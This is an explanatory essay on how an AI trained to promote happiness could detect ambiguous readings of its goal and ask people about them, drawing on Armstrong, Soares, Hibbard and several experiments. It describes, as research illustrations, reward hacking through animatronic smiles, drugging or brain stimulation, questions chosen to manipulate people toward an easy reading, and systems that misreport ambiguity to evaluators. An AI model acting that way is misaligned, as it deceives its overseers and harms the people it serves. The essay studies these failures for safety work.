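# Asking people what their happiness means in unprecedented situations

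## Happiness as a bundle of features that can come apart

AI designers often give a system its goal through examples instead of writing the goal out. People label some situations good and others bad, and the system works out a rule that fits the labels. If the goal is to make people happy, the examples all come from lives people have actually led, but a powerful system might create kinds of lives nobody has led. The rule may not clearly classify those lives as good or bad, or it may classify them in a way nobody wanted. One proposal in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing harm, is that the system should stop when it reaches such a case and ask people what they meant by happiness.

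Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and then at the company Aligned AI, developed a version of this proposal. It starts from an account of what the word "happiness" stands for.

### One word for several things

Armstrong treats happiness as a label for a group of features that usually occur together: a pleasant inner feeling, smiling, telling a survey that one is happy, perhaps certain chemicals in the brain. The group also includes features that people rarely think to mention. Every happy being so far has been a living creature, and nearly all happy people could remember the day before and were recognisably the same person from one week to the next. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer that Armstrong co-wrote, goes further and claims that every human concept outside mathematics is a bundle of this kind. The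 account of happiness does not depend on this stronger claim.

Features of happiness that usually occur together can also occur separately. A person with paralysed face muscles can be happy but unable to smile. A trivial computer program can print "I am happy" forever. The hardest such case is anterograde amnesia, which prevents a person from forming new lasting memories. A contented woman with this condition might enjoy her lunch, smile at her visitors and say sincerely that she is happy, but remember none of it by evening.

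| Case | Pleasant feeling | Smile | Says "I am happy" | New lasting memories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary happy person | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Happy person with paralysed face muscles | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Contented person with anterograde amnesia | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Program that prints "I am happy" | presumably not | no | yes | no |

The paralysed person's case is fairly easy. People care about smiles mainly as a sign of the feeling, so they can go by the feeling when the two separate. That reasoning doesn't settle the case of the woman with amnesia. Armstrong is inclined to extend the word "happiness" to include her and to find another term for the program. Someone who thinks happiness depends on how a whole life fits together might well decide otherwise.

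### Why the choice is more than verbal

If "happiness" only described the world, either choice would be harmless. People define descriptive labels in whatever way is useful, and that varies by subject. A historian needs to sort people by nationality and hardly ever by eye colour, while the reverse is true for a geneticist. A psychologist could likewise use one word for contentment accompanied by memory and another for contentment without it.

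The word becomes prescriptive when somebody makes happiness a system's goal. This goal is usually a reward function, a rule for scoring outcomes, and the system tries to get the highest score it can. Suppose a system runs a care home with two residents and scores each day by adding up their happiness, each on a scale from 0 to 10. The woman with amnesia is at 8 and the other resident is at 6. The system could move a pianist's visit from her to him, which would lower her score by 5 and raise his by 1. If her contentment counts, the move lowers the total from 14 to 10, so the system doesn't make it. If contentment without memory is not "true" happiness, her score is left out, the move raises the total from 6 to 7, and the system takes the pianist away from her. It would do the same if the other resident gained only a hundredth of a point. Deciding that she is not truly happy therefore allows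 the system to sacrifice her contentment for a gain in anything else it scores.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple model to study how bad a small mistake in a goal can become. The world has a finite number of possible states, people give each state a value between 0 and 1, and training guarantees only that the system's values agree with people's on most states. The paper proves that if people regard some states as better than others but none as perfect, a catastrophic system can meet this guarantee even when it allows only one wrong value. In the paper's example, a railway junction has two switches and therefore four possible settings. People value three of the settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, in which two trains collide, at 0. A system can match the first three values exactly but give the collision 1.0, and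 so prefer it to every other setting.

The theorem concerns what can slip through and gives little indication of how often it would. It also assumes a system whose power to reach the state it ranks highest grows without limit. The tolerable amount of error rises if people regard many states as perfect. An earlier model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, which Cross and colleagues summarise, is closer to the care home case. In that model, human value has several attributes, and under certain conditions any goal that omits one of them leads to catastrophe.

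### How a learned goal becomes ambiguous

A system that learns its reward function starts from labelled data, which are situations that people have already scored. For example, people might mark a recording of a cheerful birthday party 1 and a recording of a miserable quarrel 0.

A system can go wrong in situations that are out of distribution, meaning unlike the examples it learned from. Franklin and colleagues imagine an image classifier trained on pictures of wolves on snow and foxes on grass. The simplest difference between the two sets is the background color, so the classifier may learn to tell white from green without learning anything about the animals. A wolf on grass is out of distribution, and a classifier that had learned only the colors would label it a fox.

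Sometimes features that went together in past experience stop occurring together, and a concept built on them no longer clearly applies. Armstrong calls this model splintering. The primer's example is death. Before the twentieth century, doctors could define death as the heart stopping, because permanent unresponsiveness and brain decay came with it. Then surgeons learned to stop a heart and have the patient walking about the next day, so the old definition would have classed some living people as dead.

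When this happens to the concept a system is meant to promote, the system's goal becomes ambiguous, which Armstrong calls reward splintering. A police system meant to prevent deaths would face this problem once heart transplants became possible. Franklin and colleagues point out that it would arrest the surgeons if it kept to the old definition of death.

In the AXRP podcast episode *18 - Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong places changes in the world on a continuum, according to how much trouble they cause for our concepts. A car in a new colour is at the easy end, because it is obviously still a car. Further along, an old concept can have more than one successor. The everyday idea of temperature has at least two: the quantity that physicists define in terms of energy and entropy, and the sensation of hot and cold that neuroscientists study. Armstrong uses "concept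 extrapolation" to mean extending a concept from the cases where people learned it to new ones, in the way its users would want.

For happiness, each possible heir is a reading, a candidate meaning that fits all the labelled data but may differ from the others in new situations. Armstrong also gives a toy example of this, in which a system learns from pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" written across them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". The system then gains the ability to change the writing. The original pictures can't settle whether the reward depended on the face or the word, because the two always matched.

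The woman with amnesia raises the same difficulty in a more serious form. Contentment might count whenever somebody feels it, or only if the person can remember it later. If everybody in the labelled data had a working memory, both interpretations give every example the same score, and more examples of the same kind would not help to choose between them.

### Hibbard's proposal and the animatronics

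The worry predates this vocabulary. In the magazine column *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed that engineers first build simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then build the result into far more intelligent machines as the source of reward. Hibbard himself warned that a machine that maximised average happiness might gain reward from the deaths of unhappy people. He recommended a mother's love for each of her children as a better model than any single number.

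The best-known objection is that such a machine would get its reward from imitations. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, predicts that it would mostly manufacture cheap animatronics, mechanical figures that mimic signs of joy well enough to trigger the recogniser. He considers how many human-shaped objects display what looks like positive emotion, how large they are on average, and how much they matter morally. In nearly all human experience, these objects are people, who are about two metres tall and do matter. Hibbard's goal covers only the number of objects. That number can be highest when the objects are very small, and the smallest objects that can imitate a smile have little or no moral worth, so maximising the number leads away from people.

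Patching the goal does not solve the problem. Soares argues that if designers insist on real humans, the system may drug them, and if designers forbid drugs, it may stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains directly.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had earlier illustrated the objection with a galaxy full of molecular smiley faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, answered that this scenario contradicts itself, since the machine would have to be clever enough to control a galaxy but too stupid to tell a tiny smiley from a human face. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) repeats the point that reducing happiness to a count of smileys is hardly a sign of intelligence.

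Hibbard's answer shows that a capable machine could tell the two objects apart, but leaves open whether it would count both as happiness. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky attacked this gap. If people label photographs of smiles, frowns, cats and boats, one rule that fits every label would count a molecular smiley face as a smile, and another that fits equally well would not. The number of such rules is enormous. A black-and-white picture of 256 by 256 pixels can take 2^65,536 forms, and there are 2^(2^65,536) ways to divide those forms into smiles and everything else. The division a system settles on depends on how it generalises, which may differ from how its users do.

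Another of his examples comes closer to the amnesia case. A machine could not learn from pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece whether switching off the life support of Terri Schiavo, an American patient with severe brain damage, would be murder. Nobody in ancient Greece was on life support, so the people who labelled the pictures would never have had to weigh the considerations her case raised. Hibbard was right that engineers can train a network to separate smileys from faces, but they can do so only if they have thought of smileys beforehand.

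Hibbard later conceded in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012) that the machine would modify people so that it could satisfy them more easily. He still rejected the smiley-face argument there, and called it moot given this error. The usual account gets the concession slightly wrong. Soares, for example, cites the note in a footnote but reports that Hibbard acknowledged the animatronics flaw. The error Hibbard admitted matters more for a system that asks questions, because such a system deals with people directly and its questions may change them.

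### Stopping to ask

Hibbard had already taken a step toward asking people in 2004, when he argued in *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research* that a fixed ability to recognise happiness would be unsafe in a changing world. He proposed that the machine keep learning what happiness is, with people's agreement as the reward for getting it right. Yudkowsky objected that even if the scheme worked, the machine would end up mass-producing whatever it classed as a person saying yes. In *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, Hibbard replaced his 2001 idea with a design that also relies on questions, but the machine puts them to its own models of people.

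In Armstrong's version, the system asks when its readings of the goal diverge, and Soares likewise wants a system that can find the gaps in its data and query its operators about them. When the system notices that happiness has more than one reading in a situation, it chooses a question whose answer will favour some readings over others. It might describe the woman with amnesia and ask whether her afternoon should count as a good one even though she will forget it. The system adds the answer to the labelled data and asks again when the readings diverge elsewhere.

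The main alternative is conservatism, which means acting only in ways that score acceptably on every plausible reading instead of picking one. Armstrong told AXRP that he regards this way of combining readings as a placeholder, not yet a full method.

Asking has an obvious appeal, since the people who set the goal seem best placed to explain it, but it faces four hazards:

- People may have no stable answer to give about a kind of life that nobody has lived.
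- The wording of a question can change the answer, even when the case it describes stays the same.
- Each new situation can split the concept again, so the number of questions may outgrow anyone's capacity to answer them.
- A system that can predict the answers may choose its questions so as to lead people toward the reading that is easiest to satisfy.

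## How a system could notice that happiness has more than one reading

A system can only ask about an ambiguity it has noticed, and the labelled data don't show what they leave out, such as memory in the case of the woman with amnesia. Soares points out that people who assemble examples of happy and unhappy lives can cover only the dimensions they think of. He concludes that a safe value learner has to identify for itself the dimensions that might plausibly matter but on which it has no data, and then ask its operators about them.

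### Two concepts that fit the same examples

One obvious approach, having the system ask about borderline cases, can fail. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, an entry in an online reference work that covers AI alignment, illustrates this with an old and probably invented story. Engineers trained a neural network to spot tanks hiding in a forest. All the photographs with tanks were taken on sunny days and all those without tanks on cloudy ones, so the network learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones.

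If this network could query its users, it would test the edge of the concept it already had, perhaps by showing them random pixels at medium brightness. The users would be confused and answer "not a tank" every time. The network would then classify only very bright pictures as containing tanks. Although every answer would be correct, none would expose the network's mistake of using brightness to identify tanks.

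The network should have detected that both "tank" and "sunny day" fitted its pictures. A person who saw this could ask users which one they meant, or show them a tank under a cloudy sky. But a system that has already settled on the reading that happiness means smiling could keep asking how wide a smile has to be without finding out that people care about the feeling behind it.

Arbital lists some ways to look for a second concept. A designer could block the concept the system has already learned and see whether the same examples can teach it a different one. The system could also look for features that the positive examples share and its current concept leaves out. All the happy people in the labelled data have working memories, so this search might turn up memory, but it might equally turn up an irrelevant shared feature, such as having elbows.

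*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, describes a standard way for a system to detect ambiguity. The system keeps every hypothesis that fits the data well enough and treats a case as ambiguous if those hypotheses give different answers. A strict version, "knows what it knows" learning, classifies a case only when they all give the same answer. The system must represent the right variables, since it can't detect ambiguity about whether light level matters if it doesn't represent light level. It also needs at least one correct hypothesis in its set, or the remaining hypotheses may all give the same wrong answer.

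### Clicks and smiles

Armstrong's main example is a system that deals with people one at a time. After each conversation, the person clicks either "I'm happy with that interaction" or "I'm disappointed with that interaction". In the labelled data, a happy click scores 1 and a disappointed click scores 0.

As the system learns more about the people it meets, it first learns to recognise whether somebody arrived in a good mood. This helps it predict clicks, but gives it no reason to doubt that it should aim for clicks. Then it learns to recognise smiles, and finds in its old data that people smiled in almost exactly the conversations that scored 1. The score might therefore have depended on the click, the smile or some mixture of the two. So far this makes no practical difference, because whatever produces more smiles also produces more happy clicks.

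The difference between smiling and clicking "happy" on a survey matters in practice when one occurs without the other. For example, a smiling person might leave before filling in the survey, or a bored person might fill it in at random and happen to click "happy". Once the system has seen enough such cases, it has two readings of its goal that would lead it to behave differently, which is called reward splintering.

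Goals can also become ambiguous when two aims apply to the same situation for the first time. Armstrong imagines a system that works as both a social worker and a police officer. Some of its examples reward it for making people happy and others for enforcing the law, but none involves both. When it meets someone who would be unhappy if it enforced the law, it can't tell from its examples which aim should take priority.

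Learning more can sometimes reduce the ambiguity. The same system might work out that its programmers approve of both happy people and enforced laws, and treat approval as the more general goal behind both. It would then have an answer when the two conflict, though whether that answer is right depends on whether the programmers really wanted it to pursue approval.

### Measuring the conflict

Armstrong proposes a formula for deciding when readings have diverged far enough to matter. It starts by giving each reading a weight, which he calls its goodness of fit:

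f(r) = exp(−d(r,R) − c(r))

Here r is one reading, written as a rule for scoring outcomes, and R is the set of scores people gave in the labelled data. The distance d(r,R) measures how far r's scores are from R on those examples. The complexity c(r) is larger for rules that take longer to state. The function exp raises e, about 2.718, to the power in the brackets, so the weight shrinks as either the distance or the complexity grows. A reading that matches every label and has a complexity of 0.69 gets a weight of about 0.5.

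The alarm itself is:

Σ f(r)m(r) − m(Σ f(r)r)

The sign Σ means adding up over all the readings. The term m(r) is the highest score on r that the system could expect if it chose its policy, or plan of action, for r alone. The first half of the formula multiplies each reading's m(r) by its weight and adds up the results. The second half combines the readings into a single goal, using the same weights, and gives the highest score that any one policy could achieve on it. The difference between the halves is what the system loses by having to use the same policy for all its readings. It can't be negative, because no policy can score higher on a reading than the best policy for that reading.

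Suppose the survey system will meet ten people today. One reading gives it a point for every happy click and the other a point for every smile, so the best possible score on each is 10. Each reading has a weight of 0.5. On an ordinary day, the system can help all ten people well enough that they smile and then click "happy". The first half of the formula is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 10. The second half is also 10, because a single policy can score 10 on both readings. The alarm is therefore 0, and the system doesn't need to ask anything.

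Suppose that delighted people always leave before the survey, and that the only people who click "happy" are those the system has kept until they are too bored to smile. The system can get 10 for smiles and 0 for clicks by delighting everybody, or the reverse by boring everybody. Either way, or if it delights some people and bores the rest, it scores 5 on the blend, so the alarm is 10 − 5 = 5. If the system could make eight of the ten people both smile and click, but could still get only a smile or a click from each of the other two, it would score 9 on the blend and the alarm would fall to 1. Armstrong does not say how high the alarm must go before the system should treat its goal as ambiguous.

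Clicks and smiles mean different things on the ordinary day too, but the formula usefully lets the system wait to ask people about the difference until it has to choose between them. The alarm can also rise when the labelled data stay the same and only the system's abilities change. For example, a system that learns to fill in the survey itself can get ten clicks without pleasing anyone.

However, the weights can make the alarm very small. Suppose clicks keep their weight of 0.5, but the reading that people want is complicated and gets a weight of only 0.01. If the two conflict completely, the first half of the formula is 5.1, the second is 5 and the alarm is 0.1. The system would barely detect the conflict and keep collecting clicks.

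The formula also compares only the readings the system has thought of. Armstrong is fairly optimistic about this. He told AXRP that if a system learned from videos of happy people, "make such videos" would fit its data best, but "make real people happy" would fit almost as well for a system with a good model of the world. He added that he had not proved it.

### Smiling faces and misplaced coins

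In 2022 Aligned AI turned the pictures of faces with words written across them into a public test called HappyFaces, described in *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*. In the labelled pictures, the face and the word always agree. The algorithm also receives unlabelled pictures, some of which break the pattern, such as a smiling face marked "SAD". It has to produce two classifiers, one that goes by the face and one by the word.

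The test is harder when few of the unlabelled pictures break the pattern. Aligned AI calls the share of such pictures the mix rate. It measures the lowest mix rate at which both classifiers are right more than 90% of the time, and the average performance at mix rates from 0% to 30%. Its method reached 92.5% at a mix rate of 10%, and averaged 0.903 over the range, where 1 is perfect. The floor on this test is about 75%. If both classifiers read the word, for example, one would always be right and the other would be right half the time.

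Once the algorithm has both classifiers, it can show a person a smiling face marked "SAD" and ask which label is correct. The answer shows which of the two rules its users had in mind, and so how to label all the other pictures. A system that only detected that the picture was unusual could ask the same question, but it would learn only how to label that picture.

The next demonstration used CoinRun, a video game in which a program starts at the left of a level and tries to reach a coin while avoiding monsters and lava. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a version in which the coin is always at the far right during training but appears in random places during testing. A program trained this way tends to run to the end of the level and miss the coin, because "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same rewards in training.

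In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) let their program explore 50 of the new levels without any reward. It produced two candidate goals, which matched "go right" and "get the coin". It could then show a person two pictures, each of a situation that scored highly on one of the goals, and the person picked the one with the coin. The program trained itself further on the chosen goal, and the researchers tested it on 50,000 levels.

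| Program | What it aimed for | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule: keep moving or jumping right | nothing | 55.50% |
| Standard trained program | going right | 59.13% |
| "Prudent" program, which did not ask | the average of both goals | 65.42% |
| Program that asked one question | getting the coin | 71.70% |

The question clearly helped, but the program still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels, so the paper's subtitle, *Solving Goal Misgeneralisation*, overstates the result. The prudent program got more than a third of the benefit just by noticing both goals and pursuing their average.

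In both tests, the researchers had already decided that there were two readings worth finding, a limitation that matters more for happiness. Armstrong described to AXRP a set of pictures in which a 0 sits above another 0, or a 1 above another 1. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit. But every curve of every digit is also a feature that would give the right label, so the pictures contain hundreds. The system can tell which features to treat separately only by seeing unlabelled pictures in which they give different labels, or by knowing enough about the world to predict that they would differ. A system responsible for people's happiness would need to predict when readings of its goal will diverge, because otherwise it might not notice the ambiguity until after it had created a new kind of life.

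A later experiment with CoinRun was less encouraging. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a standard trained program ask an expert program for its next move whenever it was unsure. It rarely asked when it reached the coin in the middle of a level, and mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. The researchers then tried a detector for unusual scenes, which improved the results only to about the level of a program that asked for help at random moments.

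They traced the problem to what the program had learned to represent. To set a theoretical upper limit on performance, they trained a helper on the test levels themselves to decide when to ask. When the helper received the raw picture, it asked only if the coin was in view. When it received only the program's internal state, it asked near ledges, and more often without a coin in view (13.4% of the time) than with one (6.1%). The program seemed to have no internal representation of the coin, so its uncertainty could hardly depend on where the coin was. Similarly, a system trained only on people with working memories may never have learned to represent memory, so it would have nothing to be uncertain about when given the case of the woman with amnesia.

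Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues later published the method behind the coin result in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (2025) and tested it on six collections of images and text. It beat two earlier methods when users gave it a good estimate of how often the readings would disagree in the new data, but did badly when the true rate was below their estimate. That rate is hard to guess for lives that nobody has lived. The paper also warns that the method may find readings that differ over something irrelevant, so people would get a pointless question.

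Producing more readings may not help much. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) found that the success of the two earlier methods depended heavily on the network's design and prior training, and that adding more readings did not make up for a worse starting point.

### Novelty that matters

Armstrong's *Value generalisation Theory of Change* (August 2026) sets out a research programme on what he calls value generalisation, the ability to extend human values correctly to new situations. The first of its three parts is for a system to recognise that it has left familiar territory "in a value-relevant way". Recognising value relevance is the difficult part, because new situations come up all the time and most have no bearing on what people value.

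Suppose that on the same morning, the care home gets new curtains in every room, a resident who speaks only Portuguese, and another who can't form new memories. If the system measures novelty by how much its camera images have changed, it will rank the curtains as the most novel. Trinh and colleagues suspected something similar in CoinRun, where the coin covers far fewer pixels than the background and the monsters.

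Armstrong's alarm deals with part of this problem, since it goes off only when a change forces a choice between readings. But suppose every room in the labelled data had green curtains. "Contentment in a room with green curtains" then fits the data perfectly and is no more complicated than "contentment that the person will remember". The alarm stays quiet as long as the system can keep the curtains green without giving anything else up. Once it can't, the system has as much reason to ask about curtains as about memory. People know that memory might matter to happiness and that curtain colour doesn't, but this is knowledge about human values, which the system is still trying to learn. Soares saw the same difficulty and worried about a system that spends its first week asking about wind patterns.

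He also suggested that a system with a detailed model of human beings might already have enough information to work out that people care more about brains than about breezes, if its designers could get it to use that information properly. Modern language models are trained on a great deal of writing about what people care about, which makes this suggestion more practical than it was in 2015.

Armstrong doubts that such models will reliably notice when a description doesn't fit the case. He gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a disguised version of an old joke in which Plato defines man as a featherless biped and Diogenes holds up a plucked chicken. In Armstrong's version, a scientist defines humans by their upright stature and lack of natural clothing, and a listener grabs "one of his fellows" by the neck and argues that this fellow is too small, pale and stupid to be human. Claude defended the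 fellow's humanity. It recognised the story and remarked that a plucked bird would have made a better argument, but never considered that the fellow might be a plucked bird. This was a single prompt, Armstrong admits its wording was misleading, and many human readers would probably also have assumed the fellow was human.

He is also wary of success on standard tests. A modern image model could probably pass a test based on the tank story without needing to notice an ambiguity, just because it has seen so many tanks in all kinds of weather. For kinds of lives that don't exist yet, more data can't remove the need to notice ambiguity.

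### Whether the problem is really motivation

Some people think this effort addresses the wrong problem. A commenter on Arbital argued that even a moderately sophisticated system could detect the ambiguity, for instance by predicting what a person would say about two ways of classifying a new picture. If so, the hard part would be getting the system to take the ambiguity into account. The commenter would rather build systems that respect people's preferences in general, including their preferences about when to be asked.

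Someone replied on the same page that the system is supposed to learn from examples what a "user" is and what users want, so it can't assume it already understands these things when it interprets those examples. The commenter agreed but said that easier inferences could guide harder ones, as long as designers thought carefully about how the process starts and how far they could trust its lowest levels.

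The objection looks stronger for capable systems than for simple ones. The program in CoinRun failed to notice the coin, and better motivation would not have helped it. A system that can explain the case of the woman with amnesia but carries on regardless has a different problem. Soares compares it to people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction and go on using contraceptives. Armstrong likewise distinguishes knowing which course people would consider best from following it, so he wants to build the extension of values into a system's goals instead of hoping that it emerges. His alarm must also be built in, because a system that calculates a value of 5 has no reason to stop unless its designers have made it stop at 5.

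Designers might try to train a system to report ambiguity honestly, but *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no training method that relies only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest system, even if the feedback is always correct. This is because a system that reports what it believes can behave identically during training to one that gives whatever answer its evaluators would judge true. If the evaluators had never thought about memory, the second system could tell them that the meaning of happiness was clear. The theorem doesn't show that dishonesty is likely, and it leaves room for methods that examine a system's internal workings as well as its answers.

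## How a system could choose which question to ask

A system that finds several readings of its goal has to decide what to ask about them. Armstrong's rule is to ask for the information that best distinguishes between readings that fit the labelled data well but are hard to satisfy together. Requiring a good fit stops the system from asking about far-fetched readings. Requiring that the readings be hard to satisfy together stops it from asking about differences that don't affect what it does, such as whether its goal is clicks or smiles when the same behaviour produces both.

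Armstrong states the rule in a sentence but gives no formula. Two standard quantities each cover part of the rule: how much the system would learn from an answer, and how much better it could act with that answer.

### How much the system would learn

Suppose the system in the care home has three readings of happiness. It gives a weight of 0.5 to felt pleasure, 0.3 to satisfaction with one's life, and 0.2 to having objective goods. These are things like friendship and knowledge that are supposed to make a life better whether or not the person enjoys them. The weights add up to 1, so the system can treat each one as the probability that people meant that reading.

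The system can describe one of three residents and ask whether that person is happy. Arthur enjoys his afternoons, but he has no friends and thinks he has wasted his life. Beth enjoys her days and is satisfied with her life because a devoted grandson visits every week, but the "grandson" is an actor the home pays, and she has nobody else. Carl enjoys his days, is satisfied with his life and has real friends.

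| Resident | Felt pleasure (0.5) | Satisfaction (0.3) | Objective goods (0.2) | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arthur | happy | not happy | not happy | 1 bit |
| Beth | happy | happy | not happy | 0.72 bits |
| Carl | happy | happy | happy | 0 bits |

Expected information gain is the amount by which the system expects an answer to reduce its uncertainty. The unit is the bit, and one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. If p is the total weight of the readings on which the answer would be yes, the gain is:

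−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

For Arthur, p is 0.5 and the gain is 1 bit. For Beth, p is 0.8 and the gain is about 0.72 bits. Everyone would call Carl happy, whichever reading they use, so the answer is certain in advance and the gain is 0 bits.

The system starts with about 1.49 bits of uncertainty. If people say that Arthur is happy, only felt pleasure remains possible and the uncertainty drops to zero. If they say he isn't, satisfaction and objective goods remain with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, which leaves 0.97 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.49 bits, one bit less than at the start.

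This calculation assumes that people always give the answer that matches what they meant. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) uses a more general version, which takes the system's uncertainty about the answer and subtracts the uncertainty that would remain if it already knew the correct reading. Without the subtraction, a system would favor confusing questions, because their answers are also hard to predict. If people were so confused by the question about Arthur that they tossed a coin, the answer would be as unpredictable as before but would carry no information. If they gave the matching answer nine times out of ten, the question would provide only 0.53 bits, and a question about Beth that people answered reliably would be the better choice.

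### How much better it could act

The most informative question can still be the wrong one to ask. Suppose the home could either hire actors to play loving relatives for residents who get no visitors, or arrange shorter visits from volunteers who are honest about who they are. The actors would score 9 on both felt pleasure and satisfaction, but 0 on objective goods. The volunteers would score 5 on all three. Weighted by the readings, the actors average 7.2 and the volunteers 5, so a system that couldn't ask anything would hire the actors.

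Asking about Arthur would give the system a full bit of information but would not change its choice. If the answer is yes, people meant felt pleasure, and the actors win 9 to 5. If the answer is no, the remaining readings give the actors an average of 5.4, which is still more than 5.

Asking about Beth gives less information but affects the decision. There is an 80% chance that people will say she is happy, in which case the system hires the actors and scores 9. If they say she isn't, it arranges the volunteers and scores 5 instead of 0. The expected score rises from 7.2 to 8.2, and decision theorists call this one-point improvement the value of information.

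Armstrong's second condition leads to the same question. One plan is best for both pleasure and satisfaction, so the system doesn't need to distinguish them, but objective goods conflict with both. His alarm from the previous section also equals 1 here. When the weights add up to 1, the alarm equals the value of being told the correct reading, so it sets an upper limit on the value of any question about the readings. All of this requires points on different readings to be comparable, and the example simply assumes that a 9 for pleasure and a 5 for friendship are on the same scale.

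Jeon and Van Roy (2024), in *Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling*, prove a related result in a toy model. An agent repeatedly chooses from a list of actions without knowing what they lead to or what a person wants, and it loses one point each time it asks the person a question. An agent that first gathers as much information as it can and then acts without asking again may miss the best action, however long the first phase lasts, and it then keeps losing points for as long as it runs. An agent that asks at regular intervals forever also keeps losing points, because it loses one with every question. An agent does better if it weighs what it would learn against the points it would give up.

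### What to ask people for

So far the system has asked for verdicts on cases, which are easy to give but don't include the person's reasons. Someone who says that Beth isn't happy may think that false affection is worthless, or may just be angry with the home for lying to her. Those reasons would lead to different verdicts on a resident who knows her visitor is an actor and enjoys his company anyway.

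Mindermann and colleagues ask people to choose between scoring rules instead. In their example, Alice is building a program to buy her plane tickets. She wants cheap flights, but would pay $5 extra to avoid a stop and $3 extra to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the scoring rule until the program picks the right ticket, a $7 nonstop flight, and thinks she has finished. But she forgot to penalise overnight flights, because none had scored high enough for the program to choose it, and the next ticket it buys is for an overnight flight.

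Their method would have caught the omission by offering Alice two rules that both ignore stops. One leads to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. Neither is the ticket she wants most, but her choice of the second rule shows that she would pay at least $2 more to avoid flying overnight. Her favourite ticket alone could not have shown this. A care home could do something similar by showing relatives the typical week that each of two rules would produce.

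The researchers tested the method on a flight-buying task and a simple navigation task, with up to a million candidate rules and 20 questions per run. Well-chosen questions led to better decisions in new environments than random ones did. Choosing from small sets of rules also overtook choosing from the full list after as few as five questions. However, the method can't infer how much people care about a feature that never appears in the training environment, and this limit matters for happiness. If every resident has a working memory, every rule leads to weeks in which people remember things, so choosing between the rules won't show how much people value memory.

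A system can ask about imagined outcomes before any of them happen. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that invents sequences of events and asks the user to label each step as good, unsafe or neutral. In one test, the program had to reach a goal in one corner of a square and avoid a trap near the opposite corner. It started beside the goal during training and beside the trap during testing. Programs that asked only about places they had visited never learned about the trap, and failed 75% of the time. The program that asked about imagined positions learned to recognise every unsafe position without entering one, and never fell into the trap.

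Reddy and colleagues wanted to choose questions by their value of information, but this was impractical because the program would have had to work out how it would behave after every possible answer to every possible question. Instead, they asked about four kinds of outcome: those on which several versions of the learned scoring rule disagreed most, those it scored highest, those it scored lowest, and those least like the outcomes already labelled. The second kind is especially useful for a goal like happiness. If a system planned to surround people with paid grandsons, it would have to show them that future as one it rated highly, and they could object before it hired anyone.

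An imagined outcome also has to make sense to the person who judges it. The program has a setting that controls how closely the outcomes it generates follow what is likely under its model of the world. Loosening this setting helped in the navigation task, where the trap was far from anything in the training runs, but in a car-racing game the most realistic scenes worked best. A new kind of inner life may be harder to picture than a place on a map where nobody has been, and a model trained only on existing people may portray it badly.

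Both experiments used systems that are now outdated, and today's language models can describe an imagined life in ordinary words. The users in both were simulated and answered from a scoring rule that the researchers had written, so the experiments tested how well a program can find an answer that somebody already has.

A system could also interview people and ask for their reasons. Beth's neighbour might say that she would hate to be deceived like that even if she never found out. Her reason applies to many cases. Unlike a yes or no, it may also add a consideration that none of the system's readings contained. But the system has to interpret what she said, and its interpretation can be ambiguous too. Expected information gain is also harder to calculate when nobody can list the possible answers beforehand.

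### Training language models to ask

Language models can phrase any of these questions, but they don't necessarily ask them at the right time. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) describes a training method called CIGAsk that treats deciding when to ask and what to ask as separate skills. In one example, a user asked for a company's operating loss carryforward, a tax item, from a table with figures for 2018 and 2019, but didn't give a year. A model that was instructed to ask, but not trained to, requested more context. The user reworded the same question, and the model gave the wrong figure. The trained model asked which period the user meant and then gave the right figure.

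During training, the model is rewarded in three ways. The first reward is for the accuracy of its final answer. The second is for how much each clarifying question helps. A frozen copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without the user's reply, and the reward grows with the increase in that probability. The third depends on whether the model asks when it should. It gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous query, loses 0.3 for failing to ask about an ambiguous query or for asking about a clear one, and gets nothing extra for answering a clear query directly.

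The second reward is a version of information gain that the trainers calculate after the reply arrives. If people meant objective goods, their verdict that Beth isn't happy would raise the probability of that reading from 0.2 to 1, a gain of 2.32 bits. If they meant felt pleasure, their verdict that she is happy would raise its probability only from 0.5 to 0.625, a gain of 0.32 bits. The average of these gains, weighted by each reading's initial probability, is the 0.72 bits in the table above.

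Li and colleagues tested a model with 7 billion parameters, small by current standards, on 1,952 questions about financial tables. The answer score measures the word overlap between the final answer and the correct one, and a perfect score is 1.

| Version of the model | Asked about ambiguous queries | Asked about clear queries | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed to ask every time | 100% | 100% | 0.177 |
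| Instructed to decide for itself | 32.9% | 41.0% | 0.481 |
| CIGAsk | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |
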